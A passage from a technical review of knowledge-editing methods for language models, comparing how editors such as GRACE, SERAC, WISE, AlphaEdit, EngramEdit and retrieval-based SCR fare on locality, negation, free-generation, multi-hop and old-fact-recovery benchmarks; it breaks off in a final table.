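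The check on relations should prevent this, but Singh found that a bug disabled it when the model generated answers. Fixing the bug changed the combined scores by at most 0.003. In a separate test, the check reduced false matches only from 97% to 67%.

Another of Singh's experiments shows how much accuracy can depend on correctly declining to apply an edit. INLAY first answered MQuAKE-CF questions one step at a time and required a stored edit at every step. It got 5.0% right, because most of the questions combine one edited fact with facts that have no edit. When Singh let the base model answer the steps that had no matching edit, accuracy rose to 47.5%.

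### Benchmarks with questions that no edit affects

*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a larger test of the same decision, with 311,000 entries built from Wikidata. Each entry contains an edit, a question whose answer depends on it, and a question whose answer should not change. Many questions of the second kind share a subject, relation or object with the edit. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages.

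| Editor | Exact edit | Dependent questions | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| Edit and worked examples in the prompt | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

This benchmark clearly separates the two routers. SERAC accepts many more dependent questions than GRACE, but it also changes answers that should not have changed. GRACE's score on dependent questions is within 0.2 points of the unedited model's on all three models tested, so here too it almost never applied an edit beyond the edit's exact wording.

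Singh's criticism is more accurate for MQuAKE. Chen and colleagues, who compared the contents of eleven benchmarks, list no locality questions for MQuAKE. But *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) added out-of-scope questions for the CounterFact part of AKEW more than a year before Singh's paper.

That paper also shows why general exam questions are a weak substitute. Earlier studies of editing with passages had measured locality on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Even ROME, the worst editor on this measure, lost only 1.17% of its accuracy, while the new questions showed much clearer differences between editors. MMLU has the same weakness as a test of the router in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025). After 1,000 edits, the router declined more than 98% of 5,000 MMLU questions and sent more than 93% of rephrasings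 to the right edit. It can evidently reject questions unlike any edit, but MMLU does not test it on questions about an edited subject.

### A good boundary for one benchmark fails on another

Adding out-of-scope questions to a benchmark doesn't settle how a router should work, because benchmarks differ in which questions they count as out of scope. Zhang and Huang ran several routers on CounterFact and zsRE in *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026). The table gives the share of exact edit questions each router accepted, then the share of out-of-scope questions it declined.

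| Router | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for the edited subject's name | 0.990 / 0.980 | 0.955 / 0.000 |
| Looks for the name and words for the relation | not reported | 0.975 / 0.910 |
| Small network trained on word overlap | 1.000 / 0.985 | not reported |
| Compares sentence embeddings | 1.000 / 0.490 | 1.000 / 0.900 |

CounterFact's out-of-scope prompts ask the same thing about a different person or place, so checking for the subject's name is nearly enough to decide whether an edit applies. That rule fails on every out-of-scope question in this version of zsRE, because those questions ask something else about the same subject. The embedding router works well on zsRE but wrongly accepts about half of CounterFact's neighbouring prompts, which have almost the same wording as the edit.

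A router chosen using one of these benchmarks could therefore fail badly on the other. Zhang and Huang used the trained network for CounterFact and embeddings for the rest. They also built a harder version of CounterFact, with questions about other facts concerning the edited subject and prompts naming several subjects. The name-matching router made the right decision on 79% of these prompts and the trained network on about 99%.

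Their full editor puts the matching edit in the prompt and switches on a LoRA adapter trained to favour new answers. When the router selects no edit, a second adapter favours the original answers. On CounterFact's neighbouring prompts, the unedited Llama 3.1 model preferred the original answer 87.9% of the time, compared with 91.9% for the full system. This higher locality score means that the second adapter changed some preferences even though no edit applied. SERAC and INLAY avoid this by answering such questions with the base model alone.

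### Negated and true-or-false questions

A benchmark can also lack negative cases among its questions about the edited fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", then tested them on "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the edit had changed the meaning of the fact, the model should not complete the negated prompt with "English".

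The INLAY study tested nine editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with 2,000 edits per dataset. All nine write to the base weights, so the study gives no results for frozen-weight editors. It did not test GRACE, SERAC, WISE or MEND. The table shows the range of scores across the nine editors on Llama 3 8B. In the middle column, a lower score is better.

| Dataset | New answer after the original prompt | New answer after "not" | Accepts the new fact as true |
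|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4% | 66.9–76.7% | 46.1–76.5% |
| zsRE | 93.6–96.4% | 83.0–88.6% | 60.0–70.9% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.1–78.3% | 4.2–8.2% | 45.8–65.8% |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7% | 52.4–64.9% | 16.3–34.2% |

Liu and colleagues also reversed the experiment by editing in "is not English" and testing the positive statement. On CounterFact, the models completed it with "English" 76% to 86% of the time.

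The cause is probably that these editors alter a layer's output at the last token of the subject, here "Darrieux". A model of this kind processes text from left to right, so its activation at that token is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". Only later processing can take the negation into account, and the edit does not teach the model to do so.

The authors conclude that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets, but the Wiki-Counterfact results do not support this, because the editors produced the new answer after "not" at most 8.2% of the time there. The tables also don't show how an unedited model completes negated statements about facts it already knows, so some of the failures could reflect a general weakness with negation.

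The true-or-false test has a different problem. The right answer is always "true", so a model that called every statement true would get a perfect score. A high score would therefore prove little unless the test included false statements. The low scores are more convincing, since a bias towards "true" would have raised them.

Editors that freeze the model's weights could fail the negation test for another reason. If INLAY's router matched the negated sentence to the stored edit, INLAY would output "English" there too. SERAC can do better on true-or-false questions, as its QA-hard results show, but it was trained on such questions.

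### Supplying the earlier tokens and cutting the answer short

Even the scores for exact edit questions can be misleading. Many papers score an answer by teacher forcing, which means that the test supplies the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts each new one. In ordinary use, the model has only the tokens it has written itself:

- teacher forcing: predict token j from the question and the correct tokens 1 to j − 1;
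- free generation: predict token j from the question and the model's own tokens 1 to j − 1.

Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each name counted as one token, and the model begins with "Albert". Teacher forcing marks that token wrong but supplies "Wilhelm", from which the model can easily guess "Conrad" and then "Röntgen". The model scores two out of three for an answer it would not have written on its own. The test also stops after three tokens, so it misses any errors the model would have added after them.

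In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much these practices raise scores. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and edited models on questions the models had answered wrongly. Their realistic test puts an instruction before the question, lets the model write until it stops, and has another language model judge the result. The table shows reliability on QAEdit after a single edit, with the usual test first and the realistic one second.

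| Editor | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| WISE | 0.998 / 0.216 | 0.979 / 0.024 |
| GRACE | 0.983 / 0.012 | 0.991 / 0.018 |
| MEND | 0.942 / 0.333 | 0.903 / 0.544 |
| ROME | 0.955 / 0.585 | 0.845 / 0.555 |

The two memory editors were the best or nearly the best in the usual test but the worst in the realistic one. MEND, the only hypernetwork editor in the study, had a smaller drop in performance between the two tests. To find out why, Yang and colleagues changed one condition at a time on Llama 3 8B.

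| Test conditions | WISE | GRACE | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier tokens supplied, length fixed | 0.908 | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| Model uses its own tokens, length fixed | 0.765 | 0.996 | 0.967 |
| Same, scored by a language model | 0.700 | 0.992 | 0.954 |
| Same, but the model decides when to stop | 0.046 | 0.301 | 0.478 |
| Same, with an instruction before the question | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.556 |

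Fixing the answer length hid far more of WISE's errors than supplying the earlier tokens did. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One correctly answered "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The judge marks a repeated answer as wrong, so part of the drop comes from models that kept the edit but didn't stop after the answer. Fine-tuning had the same problem, and its score fell from 1.000 to 0.202 when generation ran until the model ended it. Training each edit with an end-of-answer marker might fix some of these failures.

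GRACE's main problem was the instruction. GRACE had taken its key from the question's last token, but the realistic prompt ends with "A:" instead. With the instruction in place, GRACE scored 0.412 when the test supplied the earlier tokens of the answer and 0.036 when it did not, so most of the 0.412 came from completing answers that the test had begun. The same effect may help explain why published generalization scores for GRACE differ so much.

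Teacher forcing distorts locality scores too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions and found that an unedited Llama 3's answers matched the listed ones on only about 33%. When given the earlier tokens, the model predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens on questions it could answer and 37.6% on the rest, so the score hardly depended on whether it could answer the question. They propose comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit instead. Their experiments cover editors that write to the model's weights, but the measure would also suit an editor with a router, because the difference is exactly zero whenever the router sends a question to the base model.

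Singh's scoring of INLAY uses free generation but counts an answer as correct if it contains the right name anywhere, so it would miss a contradiction after the name. It still exposed one inflated score. On 147 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, a standard software package counted 141 of WISE's edits (96%) as successful, but only 67% of the generated answers were right. Free generation is starting to become a standard test, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats it as a core measure.

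Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in sequence. In the realistic test on Llama 2, reliability on QAEdit was 0.195 for WISE, 0.015 for GRACE and zero for MEND. GRACE still had perfect locality, but WISE's locality depended heavily on the source of the edits.

| Model | WISE locality after zsRE edits | WISE locality after QAEdit edits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.000 | 0.184 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.970 | 0.003 |
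| Llama 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.104 |

QAEdit takes its locality questions from zsRE, so the columns differ mainly in their edits. Many QAEdit edits are ordinary search or trivia questions, much like zsRE's locality questions, whereas zsRE's edits have a more distinctive style. WISE's router had probably been using that difference in style to identify questions that the edits should not affect, and it could no longer do so with QAEdit.

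## Multi-hop tests: whether an edited fact is used in reasoning

A multi-hop question asks for something that follows from an edited fact combined with other facts. For example, if an edit makes the American baseball player Eddie Mathews a British citizen, the correct answer to "What is the capital of Eddie Mathews's country?" changes from Washington to London, although the edit mentions neither city. Multi-hop questions are the main experimental test of coherence.

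### Chains of facts and the consequences of one change

MQuAKE, a benchmark from 2023, consists of chains of two to four facts with at least one edit in each chain. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei et al., 2026) gives an example with two edits. One changes the football coach Fernando Santos's citizenship from Portugal to the United Kingdom. The other changes the UK's head of state from Elizabeth II to Emmerson Mnangagwa. When asked for the head of state of Santos's country, the model should answer Mnangagwa instead of Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa. SERAC would almost certainly fail here even with a perfect classifier, because it retrieves only one edit per question.

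RippleEdits takes a single edit and lists which other answers should change and which should not. If an edit moves a basketball player to a new team, the answers to "Who coaches the team he plays for?" and "Which team does his sister's brother play for?" should both change, but his nationality should stay the same. The question about the coach is harder for an edited model because the edit does not include the new team's coach.

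The papers that introduced the two benchmarks found that editors could change a fact, but the edited models often failed to use it in a chain of reasoning or to update related facts. More recent editors still have this problem. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of RippleEdits on GPT-J for five editors that change the base weights.

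| Editor | Dependent facts correctly updated | Facts that should have stayed but were lost |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

Losses were larger when the preserved facts' activations were more similar to the edited fact's, as expected from the two-dimensional MEND example. A fact counts as lost only if the model answered it correctly before the edit, so GPT-J must have answered most of the preserved facts in this test correctly before editing, unlike in Singh's RippleEdits test of INLAY.

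### Different layers for different steps

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, looked for the cause inside the model. They used prompts such as "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is", which the model must complete without writing any intermediate steps. To find the layer at which the model works out the country, they copied activations from each layer into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the activation represents. The table shows the average layer at which each piece of information first appeared, for questions the unedited model answered correctly.

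| Information, and the token where it appears | Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| The country, at the end of the words describing it | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| The country, at the last token of the prompt | 13.2 | 7.9 |
| The final answer, at the last token | 18.8 | 16.4 |

The model therefore works out the country in its early layers, carries it to the end of the prompt in the middle layers, and finds the capital after that. The method detected each piece of information in only 53% to 71% of cases, so the averages are rough. An intervention by Yao and colleagues supports the same order. In a question about the currency used where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced the representation of France with that of China, which should change the answer to the renminbi. Replacements of this kind worked 85% of the time on Llama and 97% on Qwen.

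WISE edits a late layer, and in this experiment its effect on Llama appeared abruptly at layer 29. By that layer, the model has usually already used the old country to find the capital. A change to the second fact, such as the UK's capital, is more likely to work at layer 29 because it only has to replace the final answer.

ROME has the opposite problem. It edits layer 5 in these models, and the edit takes effect when the edited subject's activation passes through that layer. If the edit changes the UK's capital but the question mentions only Eddie Mathews, the model may not identify the country as the UK until after layer 5, in which case it still gives the old capital.

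The results follow this pattern on both models. The figures are the percentages of multi-hop questions answered correctly.

| Editor | Llama: first step edited | Llama: second step edited | Qwen: first step edited | Qwen: second step edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 49.9 | 67.4 | 8.3 | 33.6 |
| ROME | 16.7 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 8.3 |

Layer timing can't be the whole explanation, though. WISE answered half of those questions on Llama, which it could not have done if an edit at layer 29 always came too late for the first step. The questions were probably easier than average, since WISE scored only 24.0% on the full MQuAKE-CF set, which has longer chains.

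Weight-writing editors did no better on that set. The next table compares accuracy on single steps with accuracy on whole questions.

| Editor | Llama: single steps | Llama: whole questions | Qwen: single steps | Qwen: whole questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% | 75.4% | 10.7% |
| MEMIT | 76.3% | 11.5% | 82.6% | 11.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1% | 10.1% | 73.8% | 12.6% |
| WISE | 38.2% | 24.0% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
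| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% | 90.6% | 61.4% |

Llama edited with ROME recalled more than twice as many of the individual facts as Llama edited with WISE, but it answered fewer of the multi-hop questions correctly. In the Eddie Mathews example, the model answered "Moscow" after editing with MEMIT and "Birmingham" after editing with AlphaEdit. The AlphaEdit answer suggests that information about the new country reached the later layers but the model then picked the wrong city.

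Some of this weakness comes from the base models. Yao and colleagues also studied questions that unedited models got wrong despite knowing both facts. In the worst group, they found the intermediate entity at the last token in only about 18% of cases. On Llama, it first appeared there at layer 21 on average, instead of layer 13.

CaKE trains a LoRA adapter across all layers on small puzzles that require the new fact. In one puzzle, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must give the page that mentions a certain person's country of citizenship. This resembles PropMEND's training on implied questions, but CaKE generates new puzzles and trains again for every edit.

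### Saying a new answer and using it as a step

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) disputes how much CaKE improves reasoning. In many MQuAKE questions the edited fact comes last, so the right answer is the same text that the editor trained the model to say. This was true of 241 of the 300 two-hop cases Shi used with Qwen2.5, and plain fine-tuning was already enough to get 81–89% of such questions right.

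Shi therefore tested 213 questions in which the edited fact was only an intermediate step. Three models each answered about 30% correctly after fine-tuning and 27% to 34% after editing with CaKE. Before editing, they had answered 51% to 54% of the same questions correctly using the original facts.

In a further experiment, Shi took the activation that the base model produces when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan", and inserted it at the end of the words "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. This change alone raised accuracy on Qwen2.5 from 21–28%, depending on the editor, to about 54%. The edited models could therefore still do the second step, but the edits had made them output "Japan" without representing the person's country as Japan at the point where later layers use it.

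Shi's editor, LEGIBLE, adds a training term that makes these two activations match. If h is the edited model's activation at the end of the description and e is the base model's activation for the new entity in the neutral sentence, the term is

‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²

A second term keeps the activations for other people's countries unchanged. LEGIBLE answered 62% to 71% of the 213 questions correctly without training on any multi-hop questions. Like CaKE, it trained a separate adapter for each test case, so these results don't show how it would handle many edits at once.

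The experiments also support CaKE's account of the layers. Inserting the right entity into an unedited Qwen2.5 model helped at layers 2 to 10 but not at late layers.

### Where a codebook entry would fire

From these findings, we can work out how a codebook like GRACE's would handle a two-step question. Suppose it stores the edit "Which country is Eddie Mathews a citizen of?" with the answer "United Kingdom". GRACE takes its key from the last token of that question. The two-step prompt ends by asking for a capital, so its last token will probably have a different activation, and the base model will answer "Washington". If the activation does fall within the key's radius, GRACE inserts a value trained to produce "United Kingdom", which is the country rather than its capital. The same two outcomes are possible in GRACE's pandemic example.

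To get "London", the codebook would have to act earlier in the prompt, at the end of "the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of", and earlier in the model, before the middle layers carry the country forward. In the tests on Llama, GRACE did neither. Moving the codebook still might not be enough. GRACE trains its values only to make an answer's words probable, much as fine-tuning does, and Shi's results suggest that later layers can't use a fact learned this way as a step in reasoning.

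An edit to the second step is more likely to work. Suppose the codebook stores an edit moving the UK's capital to Birmingham, and the question is about the capital of a British person's country. The question never mentions the UK, but by the middle layers the last token's activation can represent both the country and the request for its capital. A codebook at a late layer could match that activation to the stored question and return "Birmingham". GRACE would probably still miss the match, because it rarely recognizes even simple rephrasings on current models.

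HoReN is more likely to apply a stored edit, but this could make the first step more likely to fail. The tokens it averages over include Mathews's name and the word "citizen", and a match would push the model towards "United Kingdom". The Santos and Mnangagwa example is harder still, because the question needs two entries and both codebooks use only the closest one.

### Written steps as triggers

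Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. The question about Santos doesn't contain the words "United Kingdom", but if a model writes "Santos is a citizen of the United Kingdom" as it reasons, those words enter its context and can trigger a stored edit about the UK.

Cai and colleagues tested this with EngramEdit, an editor for models that have a conditional memory, which is a large table of embeddings that the model looks up by short sequences of tokens, called n-grams. Their base model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, has 68.5 billion weights, including 31.4 billion in these embeddings. At every token, the model looks up the sequences formed by the last two, three and four tokens and mixes their embeddings into the input to its first layer.

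EngramEdit makes an edit in three stages.

1. The model writes four rewordings of the edited prompt, so that the edit covers more of the n-grams that might precede or include the subject's name.
2. Gradient descent finds one vector that makes the new answer probable in all five wordings when added to the memory's output at the last token of the subject.
3. A least-squares calculation divides this change among the n-grams that the wordings use.

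Let row p of a matrix A mark which n-grams appear in wording p, and let the rows of B be the changes wanted. The updates U minimize

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λ_j‖u_j‖²

where u_j is the update for n-gram j. The penalty λ_j is larger for short and common n-grams, because unrelated text is more likely to contain them. If an edit had only one wording and all its n-grams were rare, the settings that Cai and colleagues used would put about 59% of the change in the four-token sequence, 32% in the three-token sequence and 9% in the two-token sequence.

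EngramEdit stores each update as a separate vector tied to an n-gram and adds that vector whenever the exact n-gram appears. The original embeddings and the rest of the model stay unchanged, so deleting all the vectors restores the base model. Undoing a single edit is harder because edits that share an n-gram also share its vector.

After 2,000 edits on CounterFact, EngramEdit's reliability was 99.5% and its generalization 97.0%, while its locality score, measured on neighbouring subjects, fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%. This locality test is rather easy for EngramEdit because a prompt about a different person usually lacks the edited person's name. A question about a different fact about the same person would contain at least some of the edited n-grams.

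Cai and colleagues applied the edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases in batches, then asked the questions with and without written reasoning. Each cell gives accuracy on two-, three- and four-step questions.

| Editor | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| EngramEdit | 9.5% / 2.8% / 5.5% | 36.9% / 20.1% / 15.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.9% / 2.1% / 7.8% | 12.6% / 3.6% / 9.7% |
| UnKE | 4.1% / 4.2% / 6.2% | 5.5% / 4.6% / 9.6% |
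| MoEEdit | 3.0% / 2.6% / 3.3% | 0.6% / 0.3% / 0.3% |

EngramEdit was little better than fine-tuning when the model had to answer directly. When the model wrote out its reasoning, EngramEdit's overall accuracy rose from about 6% to 25%, compared with 8.5% for fine-tuning. This is probably because EngramEdit looks up n-grams at every token, including those the model has just written. Once the model writes "the United Kingdom", the edit about that country's head of state becomes active.

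Written reasoning doesn't help every editor. It made MoEEdit, which changes the base weights, worse at every length. The comparison did not include GRACE, WISE or SERAC, but GRACE could not benefit either unless the operator changed it to check for matches while the model writes. Even EngramEdit got three quarters of the cases wrong, and its accuracy fell with each additional step.

### When the written reasoning rejects the edit

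A model's written reasoning can also contradict an edit. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that take both images and text. Its main reasoning model, Vision-R1, writes its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections.

In one case, the image shows the Central Library of UNAM, the national university in Mexico City, and the edit says that the institution is Brasenose College, Oxford. When the test supplied the words of the new answer, the model predicted them almost perfectly. When the model wrote freely, it recognized the library in its reasoning, rejected the edit and gave the original answer. The edit failed, but it was false, and many operators would want a model to question a fact that contradicts the image.

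Huang and colleagues call this failure cognitive dissonance. It was clearest with IKE, an editor that places the new fact and worked examples in the prompt. In tests on Vision-R1 with new photos of the same subject, IKE succeeded on 57.2% of questions when the photo was compatible with the edit and 10.8% when the photo contradicted it. LLaVA-1.5, which does not write out its reasoning, gave the edited answer 92.3% of the time when the image contradicted the edit.

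They call another failure structural collapse, which means that the edited model no longer produces its reasoning and answer in the required format.

| Editor on Vision-R1 | Replies in the right format | Repetitive or garbled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| LoRA | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| WISE | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| GRACE | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| LiveEdit | 53.9% | 1.5% |
| IKE | 85.5% | 0.0% |

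WISE and GRACE destroyed the format even though they leave the base weights frozen. GRACE probably did so because it trains a stored value to make the edited answer likely immediately after the prompt, where the model would normally begin its reasoning.

The remaining failure is shallow internalization, where an edit works only for the original input. GRACE showed this most clearly. Its edits to Qwen2.5-VL succeeded on 91.2% of the original questions, but on only 0.2% when the wording changed and 0.3% when the photo changed.

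Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the edited fact as a step in longer chains of reasoning. With GRACE, IKE and LiveEdit, it did so in at most 0.4% of cases and almost always relied on the image instead. With fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL used the edited fact in 62.5% of cases where the image contradicted the edit.

CRANE, the system the paper proposes, retrieves the edit, adds it to the prompt, and uses a model trained in advance to follow such edits. The model used the edited fact in 96.9% of the contradicted chains but reached the right final answer in only 40.8%. Using the edited fact is evidently necessary for a correct answer but often not enough.

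### What becomes of the old fact

An editor that freezes the base weights leaves the old fact in them, and that fact can return whenever the stored edit is inactive. Cai and colleagues switched off EngramEdit's updates for one fact at a time, and the model then favoured the original answer on average. Switching off the same number of unrelated updates made no difference.

Editors that write to the base weights don't reliably erase the old fact either. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested seven such editors, namely fine-tuning, MEND, ROME, r-ROME, MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit. In their example, ROME makes Llama 3 complete "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump" instead of "Joe Biden". If the prompt begins with the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", the model goes back to "Joe Biden". They call an edit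 superficial if it can be undone in this way.

The table shows how often the old answer returned on Llama 3 8B after three kinds of opening text.

| Editor | Wikipedia summary of the old answer | Old answer repeated | Question containing the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| MEND | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
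| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Xie and colleagues selected cases where this kind of reversal had occurred, so these figures are not failure rates for edits in general. But they show that the old answer can survive edits that score 98% or more on the original prompts. This happens partly because some late attention layers, which ROME and MEMIT don't edit, still carry the old answer from earlier tokens to the end of the prompt.

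In a different test, the edited model must choose between the old and new answers. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. They left out editors with external memories because they wanted to know whether the model's own weights had changed. They call it surface compliance when a model writes the new answer but does not choose it in a multiple-choice question.

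| Editor | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer | Chooses it after reading a passage supporting the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit made the model much more likely to write the new answer but only slightly more likely to choose it. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance and describe it as pervasive, which is too strong for AlphaEdit, whose scores for writing and choosing the new answer are almost equal. AlphaEdit's edits were still easy to override. When given a passage that supported the old answer, the model chose the new one only 5.9% of the time, less often than the unedited model did. Following a passage in the prompt is often the right behaviour, but these edits were meant to correct the model, and they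 did not make it less likely to follow outdated text.

Both studies tested only weight-writing editors, not SERAC, GRACE or WISE. The designs of these three editors suggest that their results would differ. SERAC's second model would receive the new fact along with the multiple-choice question if the classifier found a match. GRACE would probably not find a match, because the list of options changes the end of the prompt, and the base model would then choose its old answer.

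Gu and colleagues also changed each fact a second time, to a false answer, and then changed it back. AlphaEdit chose the intended answer 79.4% of the time after the first change, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third, which restored the same answers as the first. SERAC avoids this problem because it keeps its edits in a list, and deleting an entry removes that edit completely.

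## Retrieval into the prompt: what the simplest alternative costs and delivers

SERAC stores its edits as text and trains a second model to apply them. Current language models can read an edit themselves, so the second model may be unnecessary. An operator could keep a list of updated statements, look up the relevant one for each question and put it in the prompt. This worked badly in the SERAC experiments, but those used much weaker models.

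### Selective Contextual Reasoning

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, call their version of this idea Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which requires no training. Suppose the list includes a false statement from one of their test sets, that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. SCR handles each question in three steps.

1. An off-the-shelf retriever compares the question's embedding with those of the stored statements and picks the most similar ones, usually between one and ten.
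2. The base model reads these statements and returns the one that best matches the question, or "no relevant fact".
3. If the model returned a statement, SCR puts it in the prompt as an "Updated Fact" and tells the model to answer from it. Otherwise, the model gets only the question.

The base model therefore acts as its own router. The second step is necessary because a question about DiCaprio's mother closely resembles the stored statement, even though the edit should not affect the answer.

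The second step may also reject statements that are needed to answer the question. After this edit, the currency of DiCaprio's country should be the Syrian pound, but the stored statement doesn't mention a currency. A model that follows the instructions strictly could reply "no relevant fact". SCR also passes on only one statement, so, like SERAC, it can't answer a question that depends on two edits.

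He et al. compared SCR with ten editors on three models with seven or eight billion weights each. Each editor made 1,301 zsRE edits or 839 Wiki-Counterfact edits in sequence. The models wrote their answers freely, and an answer counted as correct if the target appeared in its first 30 tokens. Locality was the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct. The table shows percentages for Llama 3.1 8B on Wiki-Counterfact.

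| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 7.9 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 1.9 | 2.4 | 88.7 | 6.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5 | 42.4 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| GRACE | 95.4 | 0.1 | 98.4 | 8.0 |
| SCR | 92.4 | 83.6 | 98.0 | 35.3 |

SCR was the only method here that did well on the first three measures. GRACE again did no better than the unedited model on rephrasings, and hardly better on portability.

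SCR's lead was narrower on zsRE, where AlphaEdit nearly matched it on reliability (77.3% against 78.9%) and generalization (65.2% against 66.6%), though not on locality or portability. With the older Llama 2, SCR's reliability on Wiki-Counterfact was only 52.3%.

Even SCR answered only about a third of the portability questions correctly. Errors in the test's labels may partly explain this. One of the paper's sample questions asks for the citizenship of "Di Caprio". The edit changes it to Syria, but the listed answer is "USA", so a system that applied the edit correctly would be marked wrong.

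### Two larger benchmarks from the same group

The researchers He and Song, of East China Normal University, then ran a broader comparison with two colleagues. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests twelve editing methods and SCR after 1, 10 and 100 edits and after a whole dataset of edits. It adds a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Another language model judges whether each free-form answer agrees with the target.

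The next table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 after all the zsRE edits. ICE always puts the right fact in the prompt, and IKE adds worked examples. Neither has to find the fact, so their scores show what prompting could achieve with perfect retrieval.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 95.9 | 97.7 | 52.4 |
| ICE | 74.8 | 72.8 | 53.8 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 46.4 |
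| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.6 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No edit | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

The three prompting methods scored highest. MEND, the hypernetwork editor, and AdaLoRA, which trains a shared adapter, both scored zero. WISE, which also adds weights, did no better than the unedited model.

How answers are scored affects these rankings. On the same model and dataset, GRACE's reliability was 97.4% in the earlier study, which only checked for the target near the start of the answer, and 60.3% in this one. WISE fell from 13.6% to 2.8%, while SCR rose from 78.9% to 84.4%. GRACE probably often added something false after the right answer, as edited models did in the QAEdit tests.

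Weight edits can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts. The reasoning model averaged 53.5% on five sets of mathematics problems before editing and zero after ten MEND edits. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, it still averaged 53.1%.

Ren and colleagues (2026), from the same group, reuse many of these results, so their paper is not an independent replication. They also tested whether SCR's retrieval step could improve an editor's results. After all 1,301 zsRE edits, SCR with an unedited Llama 3.1 had 84.4% reliability and 46.4% portability. When AlphaEdit had also written the edits into the weights, these fell to 81.9% and 26.8%. With MEMIT in place of AlphaEdit, both were zero. The weight edits had evidently made the models worse at using a fact in the prompt.

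Ren and colleagues suggest a geometric cause. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For a direction k, they define the relative size of an edit's effect as

R_k = |c_k| ÷ s_k

where c_k is the shift that the edit causes in that direction and s_k is the typical size of the activations there. In the last layer of Llama 3.1, s_k is about four million times larger in the strongest direction than in the weakest, so the same shift is relatively four million times larger in the weakest. Whether this harms the answers depends on how much later layers use the weak directions. For ROME and MEMIT, performance fell as the typical R_k rose, but both change as edits accumulate, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause.

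These three papers make a strong case against using MEND or ROME for long sequences of edits, but they don't justify the call for "no more model editing" in the first paper's title. The same group designed SCR and the comparisons, which did not include SERAC, MEMOIR, HoReN or any hypernetwork editor newer than MEND.

### How well SCR preserves other answers

Ren and colleagues also measured locality more strictly, by checking whether each answer to an out-of-scope question was exactly the same as before editing.

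| Method | Identical answers after one edit | Identical answers after a sequence |
|---|---|---|
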